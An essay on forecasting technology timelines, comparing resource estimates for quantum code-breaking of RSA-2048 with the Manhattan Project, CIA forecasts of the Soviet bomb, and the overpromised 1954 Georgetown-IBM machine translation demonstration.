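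Sevilla and Riedel set the threshold for fault tolerance at a score of 1 and the threshold for breaking RSA with 2,048-bit keys (RSA-2048) at a score of 4,100. At an error rate of 0.001, the RSA threshold corresponds to about 16 million physical qubits.

Sevilla and Riedel then collected the record qubit counts and error rates of superconducting machines from 2007 to 2020 and assumed that both would keep improving exponentially. They estimated a less than 5 per cent chance of proof-of-concept fault tolerance before 2026, and the same for a machine that could break RSA-2048 before 2039. The median dates were 2030 and 2050. (The paper's closing summary has 2024 in place of 2026, but its abstract and results agree on 2026.) The trends were based on very few data points, typically 11 for qubit counts and 6 for error rates. Sevilla and Riedel considered the model optimistic because it ignored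 the trade-off between size and quality and assumed that exponential progress would last.

Riedel checked the forecast in September 2024, in a comment on Aaronson's post about Google's experiment. The model had predicted a score of 0.02 to 0.3 for that year, and Google's machine scored about 0.03. Riedel was pleased but said the match was perhaps not impressive, because only four years had passed and the interval was so wide. The comment also gave the 90 per cent interval for breaking RSA as 2029 to 2060, but the paper gives 2039 to 2058.

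The fault-tolerance forecast was right by its own measure, since no superconducting machine came close to a score of 1 before 2026. But the paper describes that mark as proof-of-concept error correction, and Google showed working error correction in 2024 with a thirtieth of that score. Google's logical qubit lasted more than twice as long as the physical qubits in it, and larger codes did better than smaller ones. A score of 1 requires a logical qubit good enough for a calculation of about a trillion steps, far more than a proof of concept needs. The 2024 result would therefore have surprised someone who remembered the forecast's wording but not its number.

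Aaronson and Riedel had a similar disagreement under the same post. Aaronson found it hard to see why useful machines would not arrive within a decade if recent progress continued. Riedel thought a decade was too soon and predicted a score of only about 3 by 2034. Asked what he meant by useful, Aaronson suggested 100 logical qubits with an error rate of one in a million. Riedel agreed that this was probably achievable by 2034 but doubted that anybody would learn much from it, so they
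 disagreed mainly about the threshold for usefulness.

### The falling requirement

The threshold for breaking RSA has changed since Sevilla and Riedel set it. According to Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring*, researchers estimated in 2012 that breaking a 2,048-bit key would take a billion physical qubits. The estimate fell to 20 million in 2019 and to one million in May 2025. All three estimates assume the same quality of hardware, so the thousandfold drop is due entirely to better algorithms and error correction.

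The 2025 figure comes from Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025). His design assumes a flat grid of qubits, one error per thousand gates and a round of error correction every microsecond. It needs about 1,400 logical qubits. At any moment, 1,280 of them are idle, and a second layer of error correction stores each of these in 430 physical qubits. Each of the 131 in active use takes 1,352. With working space for the gates, the total is 897,864 physical qubits, which Gidney rounds up to a million. The attack needs about nine runs of about 12 hours each, or roughly five days.

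On Sevilla and Riedel's index, a million qubits of this quality score about 250, so the score needed to break RSA has fallen from 4,100 to 250. Riedel's comment implies that scores grow about a hundredfold per decade. At that rate, starting from 0.03 in 2024, a machine would reach 4,100 around 2050 and 250 around 2044. Theoretical improvements alone have therefore brought the projected date forward by about six years.

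Gidney wrote that he saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing his assumptions about the hardware. Nine months later, *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues at Iceberg Quantum, 2026) made such a cut by changing one assumption. It kept Gidney's error rate and speed but allowed links between qubits that are not neighbours. These links allow the use of *QLDPC codes*, which pack many logical qubits into one block. With these codes, fewer than 100,000 physical qubits could break RSA-2048 in about a month. Aaronson, in *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, found the claim plausible but warned that such codes are harder to build, especially with superconducting qubits.

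Two more estimates followed in March 2026. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by Google, covers an attack on Bitcoin's 256-bit elliptic-curve keys, which are shorter than RSA keys and easier for a quantum computer to break. The attack would need at most 90 million Toffoli gates, compared with 6.5 billion in Gidney's attack on RSA. A superconducting machine with fewer than 500,000 qubits could finish it in minutes.

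*Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026), from the California Institute of Technology and its spin-off Oratomic, proposes a machine made of single atoms. Lasers can move the atoms next to each other, which makes long-range links easy. Quanta Magazine's *New Advances Bring the Era of Quantum Computers Closer Than Ever* reports that the team used a large language model to search for a better code. The resulting code needs about four atoms for each logical qubit, compared with 12 for an earlier high-performing code.

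The lowest estimate of the qubits needed to break RSA-2048 in a practical time came from the company Alice & Bob in October 2026. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Londe, 2026) gives a figure of 22,593 *cat qubits*, which are superconducting qubits designed so that bit flips almost never happen. The machine therefore has to correct only phase flips, which takes far fewer qubits than correcting both kinds of error.

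| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Running time | Assumed hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney, May 2025 | RSA-2048 | under 1 million | under a week | flat grid, 1-microsecond rounds |
| Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | RSA-2048 | under 100,000 | about a month | longer links, 1-microsecond rounds |
| Babbush and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | under 500,000 | minutes | flat grid, superconducting |
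| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | about 26,000 | about 10 days | movable atoms, 1-millisecond rounds |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | RSA-2048 | about 102,000 | 97 days | movable atoms, 1-millisecond rounds |
| Londe, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | cat qubits with no bit flips, 1-microsecond rounds |

Fitting a trend line to these numbers would be a mistake because the estimates differ in the code they break and in the speed of the machine, as Andersen and Greplova (2026) warn in *Expert commentary*. Machines that use atoms are about a thousand times slower than those that use superconducting chips. With only 10,000 atoms, breaking an elliptic-curve key would take nearly three years, and breaking an RSA key would take about a century. Speed also determines which attacks are possible. A thief trying to intercept a Bitcoin payment has only minutes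 to break the key, which rules out atom-based machines but not superconducting ones.

Some of the savings in qubits come from running the computation for longer. The 2019 design needed 20 million qubits for eight hours, or about 6.7 million qubit-days. Gidney's 2025 design needs about 4.5 million qubit-days, and Iceberg's needs about 3 million. The number of qubits fell by a factor of 200 between the 2019 design and Iceberg's, but the number of qubit-days fell only by about half. The exchange is worthwhile if keeping a machine running for a month is easier than building one 200 times larger, but nobody has kept error correction going for anything close to a month.

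Each assumption also needs checking. Alice & Bob's figure assumes that each cat qubit goes about 100 years between bit flips. If the interval is one hour, the number of qubits needed doubles to about 45,000. Cain and colleagues assume rounds of one millisecond, but a recent experiment on a smaller system took several milliseconds per round. Jeff Thompson, a physicist who runs a rival company, told Quanta Magazine that their assumptions about speed were aggressive. Mark Saffman, another competitor, wanted to see a million rounds on 100 or 1,000 qubits first. A million rounds would take about 17 minutes at the assumed speed, while the ten-day attack needs more than 800 million.

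### Deadlines for replacing encryption

Governments and companies have to act before these questions are settled, partly because an attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them once a capable enough quantum computer exists. A draft report from NIST, the American standards agency, would deprecate the vulnerable methods after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. The American government plans to finish its own switch away from them by 2035. Google aims to stop relying on RSA and elliptic curves by 2029, according to Quanta Magazine. Gidney doesn't expect a large enough machine by 2030, but he supports the NIST dates because he prefers "security to not be contingent on progress being slow."

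Forecasters may soon have less public information to work with. Babbush and colleagues withheld their circuits and published a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets outsiders confirm that circuits with the stated resource requirements exist without seeing them. They think it is now prudent to stop publishing the details of better attacks while continuing to publish trustworthy estimates. In December 2025, Aaronson had warned in *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”* that researchers would at some point stop publishing the estimates too, and might already have done so. The best public estimate is therefore an upper limit on what the best-informed people think an attack needs.

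### Counting logical qubits

Logical qubits vary just as much as physical qubits, so counting them instead does not solve the problem. *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* (Ivezic, 2026) describes a machine that held 30 logical qubits in 80 atoms. Google's 2024 experiment used 101 physical qubits to hold one logical qubit. By a simple count of logical qubits, Infleqtion's machine was 30 times better.

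Infleqtion used a distance-2 code. A single error makes a check fail, but the checks cannot show which qubit caused it, so the machine can detect the error but not correct it. The operators have to discard the run and start again, which works well in short experiments but is unworkable in long ones.

A dispute under Aaronson's 2024 post shows how quickly discarding runs becomes impractical as computations get longer. Microsoft and Quantinuum had entangled 12 logical qubits with an error rate of 0.2 per cent, 11 times lower than without encoding. Gidney objected that the summaries did not make clear how many runs the team had discarded. Ben Reichardt, one of the researchers, replied that the paper discussed this on its first page, and that even in the worst experiment, with five rounds of correction on eight logical qubits, the team had rejected only 30 per cent of runs. If every further five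 rounds eliminated 30 per cent of the remaining runs, about 3 per cent would survive 50 rounds, and about 3 in 10 million billion would survive 500. One run of Gidney's attack on RSA takes more than 40 billion rounds.

Discarding runs also greatly lowers the error rate among those that remain. When Gidney reanalysed Google's data, discarding 20 per cent of the ten-round runs cut the error rate tenfold. The resulting rate is a poor guide to how a machine will perform when it has to keep every run going for hours. Reichardt defended limited discarding as a valuable tool for current machines, and it is useful for preparing the special states that some gates consume.

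*Scalable logical qubits for utility scale quantum computing* (2026) proposes a stricter definition, which Ivezic (2026), in *Scalable Logical Qubits*, attributes to Microsoft and the company Qolab. A logical qubit counts as scalable only if its error rate falls predictably as it gets more physical qubits and there is a credible path to running hundreds or thousands of logical qubits together without loss of quality. Google's experiment met the requirement for falling errors. Whether a path is credible is a matter of judgement, and companies are likely to judge their own paths favourably.

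### A test for whole machines

*Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (Proctor, Hart and colleagues, 2026) presents QUOPS, a benchmark that scores a machine by the largest calculation it can complete rather than by counting either kind of qubit. Sandia National Laboratories led the benchmark's development.

The machine runs random circuits of increasing size, made of single-qubit rotations and two-qubit gates. To pass at a given size, it must on average keep at least 61 per cent of the signal that a perfect machine would produce, with 95 per cent statistical confidence. Checking the answers normally means simulating the circuit on an ordinary computer, which is impossible for large circuits. The testers therefore use *mirror circuits*, which run a calculation forwards and then undo it, so they know the right answer in advance. The circuits must also have roughly the proportions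 of a useful calculation, so that a machine can't score well by running a very long program on two qubits.

| Machine | QUOPS score | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Google Willow, 105 superconducting qubits | 216 | 20 million |
| IBM ibm_boston, 156 superconducting qubits | 204 | 310,000 |
| Quantinuum H2-1, 56 trapped ions | 1,320 | 353 |
| Quantinuum Helios-1, 98 trapped ions | 1,504 | 303 |
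| Helios-1 using error-corrected logical qubits | 40 | 4.9 |
| Needed to break RSA-2048 in five days | 250 million | 5,700 |

The machine with the most qubits has the lowest score of the four. On IBM's and Google's chips, linking two distant qubits takes extra gates, while Quantinuum can bring any two of its ions together. Sevilla and Riedel's index does not account for this difference and would place Willow slightly ahead of Helios if their error rates were equal.

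Error correction currently cuts Helios's score from 1,504 to 40, because the code uses up most of the qubits and adds many gates. It is still worth pursuing, because a machine without it can score only about 1 divided by twice its error rate, however many qubits it has. To reach 250 million, such a machine's gates would have to fail no more than twice in a billion operations, and Proctor and colleagues would be surprised if machines without error correction got much past 10,000. With error correction, the score can keep growing as engineers add qubits. The team has already raised the error-corrected score from 24 to 40 on the same hardware, mainly by preparing better states for the difficult gates.

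Scores without error correction have doubled about every 1.4 years at Quantinuum and every 2.1 years at IBM. If this continued, machines would meet the requirements of useful problems between 2050 and 2070. This forecast is weak because Proctor and colleagues expect the trend to flatten, while some companies' plans for the early 2030s assume growth four times as fast. An error-corrected machine beating every uncorrected one would be more informative. The paper projects that a machine with 1,000 to 5,000 physical qubits could do this comfortably, and forecasters can watch for it years before anyone breaks a key.

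The benchmark has its own weaknesses. Code-breaking uses different gates from the test circuits, so the target of 250 million depends on an approximate conversion. Quantinuum employees co-wrote the paper, and the company's machines lead the table. But the software is open source, so other laboratories can repeat the test, which partly answers the complaint that outsiders have to take progress on trust.

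### The machines of late 2026

Hughes (2026), in *'A new record in quantum error correction'*, reports that Quantinuum's Helios reached a failure rate of 0.0005 per cent in the autumn of 2026, or one error in 200,000 rounds. The rate in Google's experiment two years earlier was one in 1,000. Helios's logical qubit used 73 physical qubits and, as Naru News points out, only stored information.

On 2 December, *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation* (Rehman, 2026) described a further step on the same machine. Quantinuum had run a universal fault-tolerant computation, meaning one with the full range of gates any algorithm might need, while conventional processors worked out the errors as it ran. Long calculations need this real-time decoding because some later gates have to change according to the errors found earlier. Google's 2024 decoder could keep pace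 with its quantum computer, but the experiment did not act on the decoder's results.

Machines that use atoms as qubits lead in qubit numbers. Cain and colleagues cite fault-tolerant operation on up to about 500 atoms, with error rates at half the threshold, and a separate experiment that trapped 6,100 atoms but did no computation. No laboratory has combined such large numbers of qubits with the necessary quality and speed. Gidney's attack on RSA requires about 1,500 logical qubits, each failing about once in a million billion rounds. Quantinuum's record error rate for a single stored logical qubit is 5 billion times higher. That ratio overstates the remaining distance, because error rates fall exponentially as codes grow. Under Gidney's rule, quadrupling a code's size squares its error rate. If the rule applied to Quantinuum's code, quadrupling its size twice would more than close the gap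 for that one qubit.

### Failures that present noise could hide

All these projections assume that errors will behave in large machines as they do in small ones. The mathematician Gil Kalai has argued for years that noise will prevent quantum computers from working at scale. He could be right if, for example, errors tended to affect many qubits at once, because error correction relies on most qubits being free of errors at any moment.

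Google's 2024 experiment did find bursts of this kind, about once an hour, from an unknown source that did not appear to be cosmic rays. Hourly bursts that destroyed the data would ruin a 12-hour run, but an attack lasting a few minutes would usually finish between them. By December 2025, Aaronson wrote that he barely wondered anymore whether Kalai might be right. By then, machines had run circuits with about 100 qubits and thousands of operations without revealing any new kind of noise.

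Gidney, who is no sceptic, replied in the comments that this was weaker evidence than it seemed. In Google's experiments with ordinary bits, high-energy impacts had once kept the error rate from falling below about one in a million, until the redesigned chip lowered that floor to about one in 10 billion. The same paper's experiments with qubits had an error about once in a thousand rounds, which would have made even the original floor very hard to notice. Today's machines could therefore have a problem of similar size that no one has found.

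Quantinuum's record does not remove this worry, because one error in 200,000 is still five times that floor. Gidney plans to declare victory over Kalai and the other sceptics when logical qubits fail only about once per trillion of the simpler logical gates. Expected failures would then be so rare that any unexpected ones would stand out without statistical analysis. He thinks it is more than 90 per cent likely that at least one group will reach that rate before 2030.

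## The atomic bomb, which had no small version

Aaronson compares quantum computing to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Whether the comparison is fair depends on how a chain reaction works and what the physicists could measure before they had a bomb.

### Why there is no tenth of an explosion

A neutron that hits a nucleus of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, can split it. This is *fission*, and it releases energy and two or three new neutrons. Some of these split other nuclei, while the rest escape from the metal or disappear into nuclei that do not split. The *multiplication factor*, *k*, is the average number of neutrons from each fission that go on to cause another, as the Nuclear Museum explains. Each generation of neutrons is therefore *k* times as large as the last:

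$$N_n = N_0 k^n$$

Suppose a reaction starts with 1,000 neutrons. If *k* is 0.99, about 366 are left after 100 generations and practically none after 1,000. If *k* is 1.01, there are about 2,700 after 100 generations and 21 million after 1,000.

In a bomb, *k* has to be much higher. The physicist Robert Serber used a value of two neutrons per fission when he lectured to new arrivals at the Los Alamos laboratory in April 1943. Intel Today's *The Los Alamos Primer* (2017), which corrects some of Serber's figures, puts the number of nuclei in a kilogram of uranium-235 at 2.56 × 10²⁴, or about 2⁸¹. If one nucleus splits and every fission causes two more, the total after 80 further generations is

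$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{80} = 2^{81} - 1 \approx 2.4 \times 10^{24}$$

That is nearly the whole kilogram. Serber's figure for the number of nuclei was about 20 times too high, but the mistake adds only four generations to the answer.

Each generation of the chain reaction takes about a hundred-millionth of a second, so all 80 take less than a microsecond. After 40 generations, the reaction has released about 70 joules, enough to lift a seven-kilogram weight one metre. By the end, it has released as much energy as 18,000 tons of TNT, 99.9 per cent of it in the last ten generations.

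The value of *k* depends on the size of the lump. Neutrons appear throughout the metal but escape only through its surface. Halving the width of a sphere leaves an eighth of the metal and a quarter of the surface, so the smaller sphere has twice as much surface per gram and loses a larger share of its neutrons. The *critical mass* is the amount of material at which *k* reaches 1.

Any amount of fissile material short of a critical mass produces no explosion, whether it is a tenth of that mass or nine-tenths. Engineers later built nuclear weapons with small yields, but each still needs a full critical mass. The Manhattan Project therefore could not have started with a small explosion as an easier step toward a large one.

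### What the wartime physicists could measure

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need about a kilogram of uranium-235. In July 1941 the MAUD Committee, which was advising the British government on the idea, put the figure at 25 pounds, or 11 kilograms. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, although its design used more than the minimum. The estimated requirement grew as physicists learned more, whereas the estimate for breaking RSA has shrunk.

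The second quantity they could follow was *k*, which physicists can measure long before it reaches 1. If a source feeds neutrons into a pile of uranium, each one starts a family that eventually dies out. The average size of the family is

$$1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

When *k* is 0.9, each neutron from the source leads to 10 in all. At 0.99 it leads to 100, and at 0.999 to 1,000. On a graph, the neutron count stays low and then shoots upwards. Physicists can instead plot one divided by the count, which falls towards zero, and extend the line to estimate where it will reach zero. Enrico Fermi's group used such a plot while building their reactor, so they knew roughly which layer of bricks would start the reaction.

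Fermi's early piles in New York combined uranium oxide with graphite, which slows neutrons, making them more likely to cause fission. The physicist Samuel Allison gives *k* for one of them as 0.88 in a recollection published by the International Atomic Energy Agency. By late 1942 the group had moved to Chicago and had better materials. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's official 1945 account of the bomb project, gives values of 1.07 for an arrangement with uranium metal, and 1.04 and 1.03 for two with oxide that differed only in the grade of their graphite.

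These values were for imaginary piles of unlimited size, which lose no neutrons through their surface. From them, the group knew that a real pile would work if it was big enough. Chicago Pile-1, built in a squash court under a sports stadium, started on 2 December 1942. It reached a power of half a watt and a *k* of 1.0006, at which the number of neutrons takes more than 1,100 generations to double. Fermi shut it down after 28 minutes, according to Atomic Archive's *The Curve is Exponential*.

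The pile was not a small version of the bomb, because it relied on slow neutrons and a bomb has to use fast ones. A neutron takes about a microsecond to slow down, by which time a nuclear explosion is over. In April 1943 nobody had yet measured how many neutrons a fission releases when a fast neutron causes it. Yet according to Smyth, most of the physicists involved thought by the end of 1941 that a bomb was very probably feasible, a year before any pile had sustained a chain reaction.

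After December 1942 the main obstacle was producing enough material for a bomb. The two suitable materials were plutonium and uranium-235. A plutonium bomb took about six kilograms, and Smyth describes large-scale production of plutonium as "still far from attained" at the end of 1942. The first large reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, started in September 1944, and its plutonium reached Los Alamos the following February. The plants at Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, separated uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, and sent Los Alamos their first few hundred grams of partly enriched uranium in March 1944.

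Anyone who knew how much material a bomb required and how fast it was being produced could estimate by division when there would be enough. A plant that makes 200 grams a day, for example, needs 320 days to make 64 kilograms. An observer who counted explosions would have recorded none until the first test, on 16 July 1945.

### Experts who thought success was distant

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), uses this history to argue that even leading scientists can think a technology is decades away when it is nearly finished. In 1939, three years before Chicago Pile-1, Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years off, but they flew in 1903. Outsiders are even less able to judge the timing, because it depends on what the best-informed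 people know. Most of the world learned about atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima.

Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, addresses people who plan to start worrying about human-level AI when it is clearly near. He thinks this won't be clear until the AI exists. He sees fire alarms as useful mainly because they let people leave a building without looking foolish. He cites a 1968 experiment in which researchers let smoke into a room. Students who were alone responded 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10 per cent of the time. He argues that early signs of human-level AI will be like the smoke, because people will always be able to dispute what they mean.

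The forecasts in these stories may not have been mistakes. A commenter under the essay compared them to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is always 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 comes up. If an invention has a 2 per cent chance of arriving in any given year, the expected wait is 50 years until the year it arrives. About four in every 100 such forecasts will be followed by the invention within two years.

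*Failures in technology forecasting*, a reply to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Toby Ord, objects that their examples could easily be the result of selection. A writer who collects four failures from 100 forecasts and ignores the other 96 can make sensible experts look hopeless. People who went looking for expert blunders found four striking cases, but they would have been almost as likely to find four if experts were right 99 per cent of the time as if they were right 1 per cent of the time, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

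The stories themselves also have weaknesses, according to the reply. Wright's forecast comes from a speech he gave in 1908, when telling the story made his achievement sound more remarkable. Fermi had called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", and when asked what he meant, he said ten per cent. The physicist Isidor Rabi, who was there, told him that ten per cent was not remote "if it means that we may die of it". An event given a ten per cent chance can happen without the estimate having been wrong.

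A commenter on *Failures in technology forecasting* replied that hand-picked cases are still evidence if there were few to pick from. If history contains about 100 really important technologies, and both flight and nuclear weapons took nearly everyone by surprise, then at least 2 per cent of such technologies did so. The argument is fair, but a rate of at least 2 per cent does not show that experts are usually wrong.

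Fermi's case supports a narrower claim. He was right to be unsure in 1939, when he was guessing at *k*, which nobody had measured in a working pile. Once his group could measure it, he no longer had to guess, and Yudkowsky accepts that Fermi knew how to build the pile three months before it ran.

### Judging the Soviet bomb from outside

After the war, American intelligence had to forecast the Soviet bomb without any of these inside figures. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes how analysts in the agency's Office of Reports and Estimates, many of whom had worked on intelligence for the Manhattan Project, hoped to follow Soviet research through published papers. Soviet secrecy soon made this impossible, so they looked at what the programme would need.

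The analysts' main indicator was uranium ore. The United States controlled nearly all the ore that was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 per cent. America and its allies had also restricted exports of equipment for processing uranium. The analysts believed shortages of rich ore and processing equipment were holding the Soviets back.

The analysts relied on American experience to estimate the pace of the work. In June 1947 they judged that the Soviets had, at best, a small reactor like Chicago Pile-1. The Americans had needed about 31 months to get from that pile to a test explosion, so the analysts gave January 1950, 31 months after June 1947, as the earliest conceivable date.

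The method was better than the result suggests. The first Soviet reactor had in fact started in December 1946, and the Soviet bomb followed 32 months later. With the right starting date, the American interval would have predicted the test to within about a month. But the analysts treated that interval as a best case for the Soviets, and because they believed the Soviets were short of ore, they expected a much longer wait.

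| Date of the estimate | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | 1951 ("almost certain") | none given, but doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
| July 1949 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |

They had evidence that pointed the other way. In *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, a first-hand account, Lowenhaupt recalls that an engineer from a chemical works in the Soviet zone of Germany came forward in Berlin in December 1946. He said the works had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day for the Soviet Union. By January it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the entire United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for calcium of such purity, in such quantities, was to extract uranium metal from ore.

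According to Steury, that much calcium could yield 60 tons of uranium metal a month, and the analysts thought it pointed to two large plutonium reactors. But they trusted their estimate of the ore more. They reasoned that the Soviets did not have enough uranium for such a project, so it must be going badly. Lowenhaupt blamed this reasoning on hubris. Steury suggests that scientifically trained analysts were more comfortable with geological surveys than with reports from informers.

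The size of the ore reserves was also a poor guide to the date of the first bomb. The analysts estimated that the Soviets had 2,200 tons of uranium still in the ground, enough for three years even at 60 tons a month. A shortage on that scale limits how many bombs a country can build, but the first one needs only a few kilograms of plutonium. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum to the president, reported that Soviet reserves were larger than the agency had thought. The agency raised the number of bombs it expected the Soviets to build, but gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first.

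In 1949 the analysts made a similar mistake with heavy water, which can replace graphite in a reactor. A State Department note on the July estimate reported definite proof of a large Soviet heavy-water programme. If the Soviets were using only heavy water, they could not have a bomb before mid-1951. The note added that there were "not even low grade rumors" of suitable Soviet graphite, although it did not rule out a graphite reactor. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* recounts that the Soviets had chosen graphite. Soviet nuclear work was so secret that the analysts were likely to hear no rumours of graphite even if the Soviets were using it, so the lack of rumours was very weak evidence.

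The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the analysts had repeated that mid-1953 was the most probable date. An American aircraft picked up radioactive debris on 3 September. Burr (2009), in an introduction to the declassified documents, notes that the Office of Reports and Estimates was so cut off from this work that it gave mid-1953 again on 20 September, three days before President Truman announced the test.

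Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, told Congress that the estimate had been wrong by only a few months. He could say this because his 1948 memorandum had given two dates, mid-1950 as "remotely possible" and a later one as most probable. The test came about ten months before the first date and nearly four years before the second. The memorandum gave no number for "remotely possible", so nobody could tell whether it meant ten per cent, as Fermi's "remote possibility" had, or far less.

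Espionage explains part of the error. Burr writes that intelligence from the American programme saved the Soviets a year or two. Without it they would presumably have tested a bomb in 1950 or 1951, still well before mid-1953. A later RAND report, described in TIME's *Russian Manhattan Project*, argued that the Soviets had known so much by 1945 that the surprise should perhaps have been how long they took.

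### Asking for a small nuclear explosion

Aaronson made his comparison in April 2026, in reply to the commenter who had joked that a quantum computer would factor 100 in about 2426. He wrote that, to anyone who understands fault tolerance, asking when Shor's algorithm will factor 35 is like asking the Manhattan Project's physicists in 1943 when they would produce "at least a small nuclear explosion". He thought it would have been better to ask the physicists how much uranium-235 and plutonium they had, what their latest estimate of the critical mass was, and how much Oak Ridge and Hanford would make each month at full scale. For quantum computers, he would ask how accurate the two-qubit gates are, what error rate the error-correcting code can tolerate, and how many extra qubits it needs.

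This is a good answer for the years before error correction works, when the hardware can improve a lot without factoring anything new. The neutron reproduction factor of Fermi's piles similarly rose from 0.88 to nearly 1 without sustaining a chain reaction.

Once error correction works, the comparison weakens. Nine-tenths of a critical mass cannot produce a smaller explosion, but a quantum computer too small to break RSA-2048 can factor a smaller number. A laboratory on its way to 1,400 good logical qubits has to pass 50, which is enough for a 32-bit number. Another commenter, A. Karhukainen, asked Aaronson how small the smallest worthwhile "explosion" would be for Shor's algorithm. Later in the thread, Aaronson in effect answered 15, provided the machine was fault-tolerant. After that, he wrote, 2,048-bit numbers should "merely" be a matter of scaling up. Because 15 is unusually easy to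 factor, 21 would be more convincing.

The two thresholds also differ in what happens after a project crosses them. A bomb goes from its first fission to its last in under a microsecond. Google showed in 2024 that larger error-correcting codes could have lower error rates, which is perhaps the closest thing quantum computing has had to Chicago Pile-1. More than a year later, Aaronson said that nobody had yet run Shor's algorithm on a fault-tolerant machine, even to factor 15. He expects progress that looks sudden from outside but is continuous close up. It is therefore reasonable to take the lack of any fault-tolerant factoring as evidence that code-breaking is more than a few months away, but it is much weaker evidence about the next ten years.

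Forecasters of quantum computing have one advantage over outsiders in 1940. A commenter called Jeff pointed out that Frisch and Peierls were hiding the idea that a bomb was even possible, whereas everybody knows that a large quantum computer could break RSA. Much of the work on how large it must be is also public.

Ralph Kelsey, the commenter who had made the joke, replied that an argument about what will happen once the technology works means little if the technology never works. Aaronson responded by asking which step would fail, but the bomb's own history shows that physicists cannot always say in advance. Los Alamos had planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another with a gun. In 1944 the first plutonium from a reactor turned out to emit so many stray neutrons that such a bomb would have blown itself apart too early. The tiny samples physicists had made earlier with a cyclotron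 had given no sign of this. The laboratory had to abandon the design for a much harder one, in which explosives squeeze the plutonium from all sides. Gidney was warning about the same kind of surprise when he said that today's noise could hide errors.

People who protect data have to act before the argument is settled. In *A Cryptography Engineer’s Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines*, the engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) quotes Aaronson's comparison in support of replacing vulnerable encryption by 2029. He says he does not understand all the physics, but he does not see how a non-expert could listen to the experts and still put the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer by 2030 below 1 per cent. He considers even a small chance unacceptable when other people's safety depends on it. Rabi made much the same argument to Fermi about a ten per cent chance, and the argument does not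 depend on whether a quantum computer resembles a bomb.

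## Early AI programs that worked only in miniature

Unlike the Manhattan Project, which gave outsiders nothing to see until the bomb was ready, artificial intelligence research gave them something to see almost every year. In the 1950s and 1960s, programs translated Russian, solved algebra problems and played chess, all on a small scale, and several leading researchers expected the full-sized abilities to follow within years or decades. They assumed that once a principle worked, most of the progress had been made, which is the opposite error to that of people who wait for a small explosion.

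### Sixty sentences of Russian

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences, and a computer printed them in English. The *New York Times* put the story on its front page. Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, thinks machine translation has probably never had more influential publicity. IBM had built the program with Georgetown University, where Léon Dostert led the work and the linguist Paul Garvin wrote the language rules.

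The program had six rules and a dictionary of 250 word stems and endings. Each Russian entry had at most two English equivalents, along with number codes that triggered the rules. One rule swapped neighbouring words, so that *gyeneral mayor* came out as "major general". Another chose between two translations by checking the code on the next entry. For example, the program translated the stem *ugl-* as "angle" before the ending *-a* and as "coal" before *-ya*. Three more rules varied or combined these operations, and the last had the program just print the English word and move on.

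Most of the sixty or so sentences were about chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "Starch is produced out of potatoes" and "TNT is prepared out of coal". The program could translate more sentences like these once someone added more nouns. With 50 substances and three verbs, this one pattern yields 7,350 sentences, most of them false, and translating them all would bring the program no closer to translating a chemistry journal.

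The journalists preferred the smaller group of sentences about law, politics and war. Hutchins shows in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that Garvin had fitted the codes to these sentences. The Russian verb *yavlyayetsya* can mean "appears" or "constitutes", and the program chose between them using a code on the preceding word. Garvin gave "Vladimir" the code for "appears" and "law" the code for "constitutes", so the program produced "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning" and "Penal law constitutes an important section of legislation". But Russian also uses this verb to say that somebody is the director of something, and with Garvin's code the program would still have translated it as "appears" after "Vladimir".

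Garvin also left out difficult material such as questions, negatives and subordinate clauses, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. Russian has no words for "a" and "the", so a translator must decide where English needs them, and Garvin picked sentences whose translations needed very few. The program did not even distinguish nouns from verbs. Hutchins describes the demonstration as a showcase rather than a prototype, though he does not call it a fraud, since the program did produce its output from its rules.

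Dostert was modest about the demonstration, calling it the "Kitty Hawk" of electronic translation, after the place where the Wright brothers first flew, but his forecasts were much bolder. He said that in "five, perhaps three, years" machines might well be translating in important areas of several languages, and he predicted that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. That is one rule for every 200 words, whereas the demonstration had used one for about every 42 dictionary entries. He was assuming that language becomes more regular as the vocabulary grows, which Vladimir's code should have made him doubt.

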